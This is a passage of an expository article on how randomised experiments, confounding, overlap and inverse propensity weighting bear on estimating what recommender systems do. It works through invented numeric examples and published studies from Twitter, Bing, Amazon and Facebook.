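# Data-driven and experiment-driven platforms: using randomised tests to learn what recommender systems do

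## Recommenders, engagement data and randomised tests

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees. Recommenders produce Facebook's feed, YouTube's suggested videos, Spotify's playlists and Amazon's product suggestions. Online shops built the first large recommenders in the late 1990s, and social media companies adopted them in the 2010s.

Any platform that runs a recommender also logs how people respond to it, including their clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. This is called engagement data, and there is a huge amount of it. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of over half a million videos. The log shows what people did with the items they saw, but not what they would have done with other items.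 Many of the big questions about recommenders depend on that missing information, such as whether a feed makes its users angrier or whether they would sleep more with a different one. A randomised experiment, which companies usually call an A/B test, helps answer such questions by randomly assigning people to different versions of the system and comparing the groups.

### From candidate items to a retrained model

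Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe how a recommender system usually chooses what to show. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter narrows what remains, possibly billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate and passes on those with the highest scores. Many systems then reorder the list by comparing the items with each other, because ten posts in a row by the same person make a poor feed even if each scores well alone. The platform shows the result and logs what the user does. Engineers retrain the models on that log, so users' responses to past recommendations affect the models' later predictions.

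X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually open look at the scoring step, since it put the code of its "For You" feed online in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the version that X (2026) documented in May, a neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts fifteen probabilities for each candidate post. Among them are the chances that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, follow its author, mark it "not interested" or block the author. The score is a weighted sum:

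score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the working weights followed in August. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's own reading of the early December release, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and a "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested". It scores 0.0708 − 0.0557, or about 0.015. A second post with only a 5% chance of a like but no chance of a "not interested" scores about 0.035, so it ranks higher.

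The network learns the probabilities from the log, but people seem to set the weights by hand. On Mick's figures, the "not interested" penalty went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each step was exactly 10%, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a value fitted by a model. At Facebook, staff set the weights of the "meaningful social interactions" score by hand, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

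Platforms score posts on engagement because it gives them feedback on every post. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people still like the product next year, but it has no good way to connect either of those to the choice of one post at one moment. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, in the ordinary course of using a platform, that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This correlation can be weak. Until 2012 YouTube optimised for clicks, and creators responded with sexualised thumbnails; the company then switched to expected watch time.

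A recommender's ranking policy is the whole rule it uses to pick items for a user in a given situation. The rule may include some randomness, because a platform that only showed its safest guess would learn little about other items. A new policy can be a completely different model or the old model with one weight changed.

### One user, two outcomes

Suppose X's engineers wanted to know what a heavier "not interested" penalty does to the number of hours people spend on the app in a week. Each user *i* has one number of hours under the old penalty, Yᵢ(0), and another under the new one, Yᵢ(1). Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The treatment effect for that user is the difference:

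τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Nobody can compute this for a real person, because each person spends the week under only one version. In *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023) call the outcome that happened the observed outcome and the one that did not the counterfactual outcome. They also note that recommender researchers use "treatment" in several senses. It can mean that a user saw an item, or that the system recommended the item (the user might have found it anyway). In an A/B test, the treatment is usually a whole version of the system.

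An invented example with four users, where for once both columns are visible:

| User | Hours, old version | Hours, new version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Chen | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dee | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The average effect is +0.5 hours. Suppose the new version comes with an app update, and the keenest users install updates first. Ana and Chen get the new version and average 7.5 hours, while Ben and Dee stay on the old one and average 3. Anyone reading the log would see a gap of 4.5 hours in favour of the new version, nine times the true average effect, because Ana and Chen were heavier users to begin with. The new version actually lowered their usage by half an hour on average.

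This is confounding, in which a common cause of exposure and outcome (here, keenness) makes their association differ from the causal effect. In the notation that Xu and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the log gives P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes among people who happened to have version X. The engineers need P(Y | do(X)), the distribution if they *gave* people version X. Data from a million more users who sorted themselves in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

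The data from the four users above are observational, meaning that nobody randomised who saw what. If two of the four were instead picked at random to get the new version, there would be six possible pairs, and the gap between the groups would be 4.5, 3.5, 1, 0, −2.5 or −3.5 hours, depending on the pair. These gaps average exactly 0.5 hours, so random assignment gives the right answer on average, although with four people any single draw can be far off.

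Large groups reduce the second problem, chance differences between the groups. Heavy and light users end up on both sides in nearly equal shares, and so do insomniacs, teenagers and people going through a divorce. Nobody has to measure these traits or even think of them, which is the main advantage of randomising over adjusting logged data for the traits it happens to record. The typical error from an unlucky draw shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users halve it. *Engineering for a Science-Centric Experimentation Platform* (Diamantopoulos, Wong and colleagues, 2019), which describes Netflix's testing system, explains that if everything except the treatment is the same, any difference in the metric comes from the treatment or from noise. Researchers then use a statistical test to judge whether noise alone could plausibly have produced a difference that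 large.

### Which effect?

"The effect of the new version" is still too vague to estimate. The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand, and one experiment can serve several. Netflix's system computes three kinds:

- the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], over all users in the test
- the same average within a subgroup, such as users in one country
- the effect at a given point in time, which shows whether an early change fades or lasts

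These can easily disagree. In the table the average is positive and the heaviest user loses an hour.

A company about to launch a change usually wants something else again, the total treatment effect: the difference between everyone having the new version and everyone having the old one. For a platform with *n* users it is

TTE = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0)]

Each bracket now lists the version of every user on the platform, because what happens to Ben may depend on what Ana got. An A/B test never produces either of these two worlds. It produces a mixed one, with both versions running side by side. To get from the mixed world to the launch decision, analysts generally assume that a user's outcome depends on that user's own version and on nobody else's:

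Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

This is the core of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, which also requires that "the new version" be the same for everyone who gets it. If SUTVA holds, the total treatment effect equals the average treatment effect, and a test on a random sample of users is enough to estimate it. That seems a fair approximation for a film service where people mostly watch alone. It fits a social network less well, because the version one user gets can affect other users, which statisticians call interference. For example, if the new penalty leads Ana to post less, Ben sees fewer of her posts, whichever version he has.

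### Two ways for a platform to learn

A data-driven platform learns by predicting behaviour. It logs what users do, fits models to predict it, tests them on part of the log they have not seen, and deploys the one that predicts best. This requires systems that can store user histories, train models and respond within a fraction of a second when someone opens the app.

The experiment-driven approach starts from a decision that someone has to make. The platform assigns versions at random, records who got which, estimates the effect on a chosen metric and then decides whether to launch. Diamantopoulos and colleagues describe how Netflix's software pulls the log data for a test, adds information about the users, computes the metrics, runs a statistical model and draws graphs for the people making the decision. The data are mostly the same logs of clicks and viewing hours that a data-driven platform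 uses, with an added column for the randomly assigned version.

The names "data-driven" and "experiment-driven" are only loose descriptions, since people who run experiments also call their own work data-driven. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023) includes the wish to make "data-driven decisions" in its first tenet for organisations that want to experiment.

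Large companies use both approaches. Spotify builds its recommenders with its machine-learning tools and evaluates them with a separate set of experimentation tools, as Zhao and Schultzberg explain in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*. An engineer who worked on Instagram's ranking writes in Future's *Forget open source algorithms focus on experiments instead* that a ranking team might run thousands of A/B tests at the same time.

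Even a company with plenty of logs needs experiments to test new features. Kohavi (2012) gives an example from Amazon, where the engineer Greg Linden wanted to show recommendations based on what shoppers already had in their carts. These might sell more items per order, or they might distract shoppers on their way to the checkout and lose the sale. The highest-paid person with an opinion wanted the project stopped. Logs couldn't settle the question because no shopper had yet seen such a page, but a simple experiment showed that the feature was a huge success.

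Researchers can sometimes answer a causal question from logs, though, if something close to a random change occurs naturally. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) looks for sudden surges of traffic to one product's page on Amazon while demand for the product recommended there stays flat. In an invented example, 1,000 extra visits to the page bring 30 extra clicks on the recommendation, so the recommendation causes about 3 clicks per 100 visits. The method assumes that demand for the recommended product really is flat, and it works only for products that have a surge. It also measures only clicks on a recommendation by visitors who arrived during a surge.

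Hardly anyone disputes that both kinds of evidence are useful, but there is disagreement about how much each can show. The encyclopedia entry recommends observational studies where experiments are impossible and calls them less trustworthy. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives them a larger role and proposes combining the two approaches, as climate science and epidemiology have had to. The choice of method depends largely on the question. An A/B test is close to ideal for finding out whether a new weight raises viewing hours over the next month. It is poorly suited to measuring what fifteen years of algorithmic feeds have done to a country's politics, because no one can keep a random half of the country off such feeds, and the people in any control group still live among everyone else.

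The available evidence also depends on who is studying the recommender. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, note that large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results, while outsiders have no reliable way to run any. Regulators and academics therefore often have to choose between observational evidence and none. For this reason, Thorburn and colleagues want outsiders to have access to experiments, not just data.

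Randomisation cannot correct a poor choice of outcome. Before a test, a company decides what it will count as success, and *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, gives active days per user as an example. A platform can calculate such measures from its logs, but it has to ask people whether they feel their time was well spent, and Stray and colleagues say that such surveys typically reach a very small fraction of users. When Instagram introduced algorithmic ranking, according to the engineer's account in Future, interaction with the product rose significantly in the tests, but the quality of experience that users reported did not change significantly. The team judged the change "net good", and it became the default for everyone.

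## Why engagement logs alone cannot identify the effect of a recommendation

Suppose a streaming service recommends a documentary to half of its users. The log records what share of them watched it, and what share of the other half watched it on their own. The difference between the two rates is usually a wrong estimate of the recommendation's effect, for reasons that a few lines of algebra show.

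### The gap in the log

Let Z be 1 for users who got the recommendation and 0 for those who did not, and let Y be 1 if a user watched the film. A user's potential outcomes are Y(1) with the recommendation and Y(0) without it. People who got the recommendation reveal their Y(1), and everyone else reveals their Y(0), so the gap in the log is

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]

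Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | Z = 1], the rate at which the people who got the recommendation would have watched without it:

gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] + { E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] }

The part before the braces is the recommendation's average effect on the people who got it. The part in braces is selection bias, which is how much more those people would have watched than the others without the recommendation. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same result and notes that the bias can be arbitrarily large if the outcome has no upper limit. Assigning the recommendation by coin toss would make the bias zero on average.

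A recommender shows a film to people who are likely to watch it, not to people chosen at random. Most of the people it selects are also those most likely to find the film without a recommendation. Better predictions will therefore often increase the bias in an effect estimated from engagement logs.

To put numbers on this, take 200 users, of whom 100 are documentary fans. The system recommends the film to 90 of the fans and 10 of the others. A fan watches with probability 0.6 after a recommendation and 0.5 without one. For the others, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The recommendation raises everyone's chance of watching by exactly 0.10, and on average the log looks like this:

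| | Got the recommendation | Of whom watched | No recommendation | Of whom watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 90 | 54 | 10 | 5 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 100 | 14 |

The watch rate is 0.56 among the 100 people who got the recommendation and 0.14 among everyone else, a gap of 0.42. Without the recommendation, those 100 people would have watched at a rate of 0.46 (45 of the 90 fans and 1 of the 10 others). So the true effect is 0.10, and the gap is more than four times as large because the other 0.32 is selection bias.

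Nobody knows how much people on a real site would have watched or bought without recommendations, but the study of traffic surges on Amazon gives a rough idea. In browsing logs from 2.1 million people, clicks on recommendations made up about 30% of visits to product pages. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* concludes that, for the roughly 4,000 products with usable surges, at least 75% of the visits from recommendations would probably have happened anyway. For example, someone who looks at winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat may well have been about to search for a hat. If the same proportion held across the whole site, recommendations would cause about 8% of visits, not 30%. But that extrapolation is shaky because the products with surges were unusually popular and included many ebooks.

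A company can also choose the wrong recommender if it credits recommendations with purchases people would have made anyway. Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, compared models on partly synthetic data that included whether each user would buy each item with and without a recommendation. In the dataset built from supermarket purchases, people bought 18.7% of the items recommended by a standard model and 13.6% of those recommended by a model designed to find products whose sales a recommendation would increase. Yet the standard model's recommendations raised the purchase rate by 3.0 percentage points, and the other model's by 5.1. A company that counted only purchases of recommended items would have picked the standard model, even in a randomised test. Counting all purchases, whether or not the items were recommended, avoids this mistake.

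### Adjustment and overlap

If the streaming service has recorded who is a fan, it can compare like with like. Among fans, the watch rates are 54/90 = 0.6 with the recommendation and 5/10 = 0.5 without it. Among the others they are 2/10 = 0.2 and 9/90 = 0.1. Both differences are 0.10, and so is their average over the whole population:

τ = Σₓ P(X = x) · { E[Y | Z = 1, X = x] − E[Y | Z = 0, X = x] }

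X stands for the recorded traits, in this case only fan status. The raw gap compares a group that is 90% fans with one that is 10% fans, whereas this formula gives both groups the same share of fans.

The adjustment works if, among people with the same recorded traits, getting the recommendation is unrelated to the potential outcomes, an assumption called ignorability or unconfoundedness. Suppose it fails because the ten fans who got no recommendation had hardly opened the app that month. The log might show that fans who got the recommendation watched at a rate of 0.6 and those who didn't at 0.2, so adjusting for fan status would put the effect on fans at 0.4. If the recommendation had raised the rate by only 0.1 among the 90 fans who got it, nothing in the log would look odd.

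In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used three hours of logs from the search engine Bing to examine whether a strong ad at the top of the results helps or hurts the ad below it. When the system predicted many clicks for the top ad, people clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time, against 6.2% on other pages. But the pattern reversed when the team split the pages by the clicks predicted for the second ad. Where that prediction was low, people clicked on the second ad 4.8% of the time with a strong top ad and 5.1% without one. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The likely explanation is that people who search intending to buy something click more on every ad. Splitting the pages again by something Bing had not recorded might reverse the pattern once more, so the logs alone cannot show whether a strong top ad helps or hurts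 the second.

Researchers cannot test ignorability from the log alone, because the test would need the potential outcomes that did not happen. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* that estimates of a recommendation's effect depend on causal assumptions just as much when the dataset is huge. Researchers have to argue for ignorability from what they know about who got the recommendation and why, and comparisons with randomised experiments have sometimes shown such arguments to be wrong.

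A platform has an advantage over a hospital studying its doctors' choices, because the platform's engineers know exactly which inputs the ranking software uses. If they adjust for all of those inputs, no other factor can influence both the recommendation and the outcome. But a ranker with no random element always gives the same output for the same inputs. Among users with identical inputs, either everyone got the recommendation or no one did, so the logs contain no comparison group.

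Adjustment therefore also requires overlap, which means that every kind of user has some chance of getting the recommendation and some chance of not getting it:

0 < P(Z = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x

Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they can't check ignorability. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that each extra trait makes ignorability more believable but overlap harder to satisfy. With dozens of traits, many combinations contain only people who got the recommendation or only people who did not. Analysts then usually fit a regression, which fills in the missing comparisons by assuming a shape for the relationship between the traits and the outcome. In his textbook, Ding calls the sensitivity of the results to this choice the biggest problem with the method, and warns that people may try many models and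 report the one they like.

In the worst case, overlap fails completely. Change the example so that the system recommends the film to all 100 fans and to nobody else. The log now shows that 60 of the 100 fans watched, and 10 of the 100 others. At least two different stories fit these numbers:

- Fans would have watched half the time anyway, so the recommendation raised their watch rate by 0.1.
- Fans would never have come across the film by themselves, so the recommendation raised their watch rate by 0.6.

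Both stories produce the same log because every fan in it received a recommendation. With a billion users, the service would know the rates of 0.6 and 0.1 very precisely, but both stories would still fit the log. The raw gap of 0.5 is far larger than the effect in one story and slightly smaller than the effect in the other. An analyst could get an effect of 0.5 by assuming that fans without a recommendation would behave like the non-fans, but that answer would come from the assumption rather than the log. The log shows only that the effect of a recommendation on fans lies between −0.4 (if every fan would have watched without one) and 0.6 (if none would have).

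Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it. The effect on fans is not identifiable here. To identify it, the service needs either another assumption or a few fans who, by chance, do not get the recommendation.

### Position, retraining and changing tastes

Whether people click on an item depends partly on where it appears on the screen. Xu and colleagues describe a common model of this, in which the response is a product, Y = O · R. O is 1 if the user came across the item, and R is 1 if the item was relevant to them. When the log shows a zero, the user may not have wanted the item or may never have scrolled that far. Suppose two posts are equally good, and 30% of the people who notice either one click on it. If 90% of users notice the post at the top and 20% notice the one in tenth place, the click rates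 will be 27% and 6%. A model that learns from these clicks without allowing for position will rate the top post more than four times as highly and keep it at the top.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates real click rates with a curve that gives the item at rank *n* a weight of n^(−0.8). An item in tenth place therefore has to appeal to a user 6.3 times as much as the top item to get the click. Engineers can correct for position by dividing clicks by the chance that users notice each slot, but they have to estimate that chance first, for example by occasionally swapping two posts at random.

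Retraining can make such errors grow, because the model's new training data come from its own earlier choices. Suppose two songs would each appeal to half of all listeners. By chance, the system plays the first to 60 people and the second to 40, and logs 30 and 20 likes. If it ranks songs by number of likes, it will then play the first to everybody. The first song's total keeps rising while the second's stays at 20, so the first seems to be better. Joachims, London and colleagues call this the rich-get-richer effect in *Recommendations as treatments* (2021). They give the example of a film service that mostly recommends superhero blockbusters. It may never gather enough data to show that a particular user who quite likes superheroes would much prefer a horror film set in Sweden.

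Chaney and colleagues simulated the underlying problem, which they call algorithmic confounding. At each step of their model, ten new items arrive and each of 100 users chooses one item. Each user gets a fixed utility from each item. The team compared six recommenders, including one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that used the true utilities. To measure how alike users' behaviour became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

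When the recommenders trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, and then the difference faded. When they retrained at every step, all the realistic recommenders made the pairs more alike than the ideal one did, and this excess similarity kept growing without any gain in utility. The users who got the least utility were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Simulated users follow simple rules, so these results show that the loop can have these effects, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

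The same loop distorts offline tests. Developers often hide part of a log and score a new model on how well it predicts the hidden part. Chaney and colleagues warn that if an old recommender helped to produce the log, the test favours new models that resemble the old one. Their example is MovieLens, a set of film ratings that many researchers use to compare recommenders. The ratings come from a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which matches people with similar histories, so collaborative filtering will probably do well on them. Live tests can have a related problem, since two algorithms in a test may train on each other's data.

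Chaney and colleagues assume that people's tastes stay fixed, but a real recommender may change them. Someone who gets true-crime suggestions every evening may come to love true crime, and the log will show more and more clicks on it. The log would look much the same if that person had loved true crime all along and the system had gradually become better at predicting their taste.

If tastes do change, adjusting for them can hide the effect the analyst is looking for. In the documentary example, suppose a month of recommendations turns 30 out of 100 non-fans into fans. The service then recommends the film to all 100, and 32 of them watch it (18 of the 30 new fans and 14 of the 70 others). Without that month, 20 would have watched, so the month of recommendations caused 12 extra viewings. But an analyst who compares people who had that month with people who did not, matching fans with fans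 and non-fans with non-fans, will find no difference, because the whole effect came from people becoming fans.

The traits that are safe to adjust for are those the treatment did not affect, called pre-treatment variables. When people have used a platform for years, few measures of their taste are sure to qualify, because earlier recommendations may have influenced them.

### Engagement, well-being and belief

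A company may know for certain that a new ranking policy adds half an hour of viewing per evening and still not know whether its users are better off.

The correlation between engagement and what people value may not hold when a policy pushes engagement up. For example, people with free evenings might watch for three hours and rate their evening 8 out of 10, while busy people watch for one hour and rate theirs 6. Across users, each extra hour goes with one more point. Suppose a new policy then keeps everyone up watching for an extra half hour, and everyone's rating drops by half a point. A randomised test would measure the extra viewing correctly, but anyone who used the correlation to convert viewing into satisfaction would wrongly predict a rise of half a point.

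Engagement can differ from value partly because people choose items before they know what they will get. In Chaney and colleagues' model, users can foresee only part of an item's utility, and only that part affects their choice. Misleading thumbnails exploit this. Bottou and colleagues mention deceptive search ads that attract many clicks and send people to spam sites. Such ads would look successful in an experiment that measured clicks.

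Logs are an even worse guide to beliefs. Two people may spend the same time watching a video claiming that the moon landing was faked, one because they believe it and the other because they want to argue against a cousin who does. A headline can also change the mind of someone who scrolls past without clicking, which leaves almost no trace in engagement data. Experimenters can instead survey people about their well-being and beliefs. Random assignment works as well for survey answers as for clicks, provided that the two groups are equally willing to respond.

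### Weighting a randomised log

Correcting for who gets which recommendation is much easier if the ranking policy picks items partly at random and the platform records each item's propensity, the probability that the system picks it for a given user. Engineers can then use the log to estimate how a new policy would have performed without launching it. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the policy that produced the log is called the logging policy.

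The basic method is inverse propensity weighting. In the version that Joachims and colleagues give, the estimated value of a new policy π is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the situation at visit *i* (the user, the time of day and so on), aᵢ is the item that the system picked, and rᵢ is the response, such as 1 if the user watched. The logging policy picked that item with probability π₀, and the new policy would pick it with probability π. A response therefore counts for more if the new policy would pick the item more often than the old one did. The estimate is right on average because π₀ cancels:

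Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) · r(x, a)

Suppose that in the documentary example a random number generator decided who got the recommendation, with a chance of 0.9 for each fan and 0.1 for everyone else. We can estimate the watch rate if everyone got the recommendation by counting each of the 54 fans who watched after a recommendation 1/0.9 times and each of the 2 others 10 times, which gives (54/0.9 + 2/0.1)/200 = 0.40. The same method estimates the watch rate if nobody got the recommendation from the 5 fans and 9 others who watched without one, which gives (5/0.1 + 9/0.9)/200 = 0.30. The difference of 0.10 is the true effect.

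The drawback is variance. The estimate depends heavily on the two non-fans who watched after a recommendation. If three had watched instead, the estimated effect would have been 0.15. In a group with watch rate *m* and propensity *p*, each user contributes a variance of m/p − m², compared with m − m² if the whole group gets the recommendation. For the non-fans, these variances are 1.96 and 0.16, so the service needs about 12 times as many of them for the same precision. With a propensity of 0.01, it would need about 125 times as many. With a propensity of zero, the formula divides by zero. Overlap is therefore still necessary, because the estimate is trustworthy only if the logging policy had some chance of picking every item that the new policy might pick.

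This requirement is hard to meet for feeds. There are about 10²⁷ ways to arrange ten posts chosen from 500 candidates, so the propensity of any particular list is usually tiny. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes existing methods as "severely ineffective" when the logging policy has no randomness, and develops a new method for that case. Any such method has to replace the missing variation with something else, such as an assumption about how people respond to lists.

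Engineers can reduce the variance in several ways, though these usually add some bias. They can cap the largest weights or drop the visits that carry them. They can also fit a model that predicts responses and use the weights only to correct its errors. Bonner and Vasile (2017), in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation*, trained a recommender on a large ordinary log combined with a small sample of completely random recommendations. On film-rating data, it outperformed both standard models and weighting-based models. They note that a completely random log would be ideal for learning, but the recommendations would be too poor to give to everyone. Weighting may also weaken the feedback loop. When Chaney and colleagues tried it in their simulation with repeated retraining, utility rose and the excess similarity fell, although they call this a preliminary exploration.

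A test at Bing shows how well weighting can work with deliberate randomness. An ad must reach a minimum score to appear above Bing's search results. Over five weeks, Bottou and colleagues multiplied this minimum by a random factor, mostly between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data on 22 million result pages. They used this one log to estimate the ads, clicks and revenue per page that Bing would have had with other minimums. To check the estimates, they lowered the minimum by about 18% on a separate set of pages, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of ads above the results, and the changes in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

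The estimates were much less certain for minimums outside the range the team had tried. Bottou and colleagues therefore separate two sources of uncertainty. One is having too few pages, which the team can fix by collecting more data in the same way. The other is a log that hardly covers the settings of interest, which the team can fix only by changing the randomisation.

Choosing how much to randomise is itself hard, because the logging policy serves real people. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains why estimates are so sensitive to the logging policy and notes that little is known about how best to design one. Designing one is especially hard when there are many possible items and people rarely click even on good ones.

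### Long-run and social effects

Off-policy evaluation usually treats the visits in the log as given and estimates only how each would have gone under the new policy. For a small change over a few weeks, that may be close enough. Over a year, a new policy can affect who comes back and what they like, so the visits themselves would be different. Bottou and colleagues stated explicitly that they were estimating what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they randomised individual page views rather than users to match that question. If Bing had actually shown more ads for a year, people might have learned to ignore them, and advertisers might have changed their bids.

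Engineers could weight whole histories instead of single visits, but the weight of a history is the product of the weights at each step, which quickly becomes enormous. Suppose the service makes one recommendation a day, and the old policy has a 50% chance of picking what the new policy would pick. The two would agree for 30 days in a row with a chance of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so a user whose month happened to match the new policy would count about a billion times.

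Effects between users cause a similar problem. Suppose a social network wants to know what would happen if it gave angry posts less reach. In a partly random log, some visits will have an angry post far down the feed by chance. But if the network ranked angry posts low for everyone for a month, the people who write them would get fewer replies and might start writing something else. Reweighting the logged visits cannot show how people would behave in such a month, because none of those visits took place under these conditions.

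## Observational estimates checked against randomised experiments

Researchers cannot test ignorability from a log alone, but they can check how observational methods perform against randomised experiments. In a within-study comparison, they set aside the experiment's control group, estimate the same effect for the same population from observational data, and compare the result with the experimental estimate.

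The economist Robert LaLonde published a famous early example in 1986, using an experiment on a job training programme. He replaced the randomised control group with people from separate datasets, such as a national household survey. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer point out in *Close Enough?* (2022) that most of those people had no use for the programme.

A gap between observational and experimental estimates doesn't always come from confounding. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) describes comparisons in which the experiment and the survey used different questions. Two later studies avoided this by randomly assigning some participants to an experiment and letting the rest choose their treatment. But they had only 445 and 202 participants, too few to show whether there was any bias to remove. Large platforms have millions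 of users and log the same behaviour for all of them, so they can run much better comparisons.

### Four features on Twitter

Whenever a platform lets users turn a feature off, it creates a possible observational study, because analysts can compare the people who keep the feature with those who don't. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested this idea on four Twitter features that were on by default:

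- push notifications chosen by an algorithm, such as news that someone has tweeted for the first time in a while
- email digests chosen by an algorithm
- the personalised timeline, which users could swap for a chronological one
- the quality filter, which hid notifications that a model predicted to be low-quality

For the notifications and emails, the outcome was minutes spent on Twitter, and for the timeline it was minutes spent on the timeline. For the filter, the team counted how often users blocked strangers who had mentioned them.

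Each comparison covered millions of users, whom Twitter had randomly assigned to a treatment or a control group. The control group never got the feature, whatever their settings. The treatment group had it unless they opted out, and between 1% and 10% did. For the observational estimates, the team ignored the control group and compared users who kept the feature with those who opted out, as an analyst would have to do if Twitter had never run an experiment.

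The estimand was the average effect on people who kept the feature. The experiment can't compare these people directly with the control group, which includes some who would have opted out. Instead, the team used

effect on keepers = (treatment group mean − control group mean) / share who kept the feature

This assumes that people who opt out behave as if they had never had the feature. Milli and colleagues give an example where that would fail: friend suggestions may already have built someone's network before they turn the suggestions off.

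In an invented example, 95% of users keep the timeline, which raises their time from 20 to 22 minutes a day. The other 5% are heavy users who opt out and spend 40 minutes a day either way. The treatment group averages 22.9 minutes and the control group 21. Dividing the 1.9-minute difference by 0.95 gives 2 minutes, the true effect on users who keep the timeline. Comparing those users with the ones who opt out gives 22 − 40 = −18 minutes.

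The team tried four observational estimators. The first was this raw difference in means. Exact matching compared each keeper with opt-outs who matched them on whether they had a profile picture, a protected account and open direct messages. Regression adjustment fitted a linear model to the opt-outs and used it to predict what each keeper would have done without the feature. Weighting made the opt-outs as a group resemble the keepers by counting each opt-out e/(1 − e) times, where e is the estimated probability that someone with the same traits keeps the feature.

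Regression and weighting used twelve covariates (recorded traits), including the three from exact matching. The other nine were the account's age; its numbers of tweets, followers and followed accounts; its settings for location and personalised ads; and whether it was verified, restricted for breaking the rules or marked as sensitive.

None of the four observational methods accurately estimated the effect of any of the four features. In the experiments, personalised notifications, emails and timelines increased the time people spent, but every observational estimate showed a decrease. For the quality filter, the methods got the sign right but overstated the fall in blocking by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

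The usual diagnostic would not have revealed a problem. After weighting, the group averages for almost all the covariates differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which analysts generally accept as balanced. But that check covers only recorded traits. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026) review causal designs in social media research in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* and likewise argue that balance alone cannot establish that two groups are comparable.

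The timeline test is a slightly less reliable benchmark than the others. Its analysis included only people who visited Twitter at least once and used a single type of timeline throughout. The feature itself could affect who meets those conditions, so the randomised groups may have become slightly less comparable. The two notification tests don't have this problem, and the observational estimates failed in the same way there.

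### The Catch-22

Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for the wrong signs. People who opt out may be "power users", who know the settings well and would use Twitter a lot anyway. Or they may dislike personalisation and spend more time on Twitter without it.

They also draw a general lesson, which they call a "Catch-22". Platforms give users choices because people are complicated and nobody has a model good enough to choose for them. But an observational study of those choices has to account for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, which seems to require such a model. They say this is not a formal contradiction, and they make an exception for designs that avoid confounding in another way, such as natural experiments.

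The argument probably sets too strict a standard. An analyst needs measurements that capture the relevant differences between users, but doesn't need to understand why people opt out. The number of minutes each user spent on Twitter before the feature existed might be a proxy for many unknown motives. None of the twelve covariates measured recent time on the site, with good reason, because a default setting has no start date for each user and therefore no "week before treatment" to measure. The Twitter results could therefore reflect a deep problem with user choice or just a shortage of good measurements.

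### 663 advertising experiments

Who sees an ad on Facebook depends largely on an auction rather than a user setting, so observational methods should do better here than in the Twitter study if user choice were the main obstacle. Gordon and colleagues also had far more data than the Twitter team, with over 5,000 features, including users' interests, recent activity, past dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own predictions of how they would respond to the ad.

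The 663 US experiments started between November 2019 and March 2020, and the median one had 7.4 million users. Facebook randomly split each advertiser's target audience into test and control groups. When the ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed that person the runner-up ad instead. In the median test group, 77% of people saw the ad at least once. The observational estimates compared these people with the 23% who did not see it, a design much like the one at Twitter.

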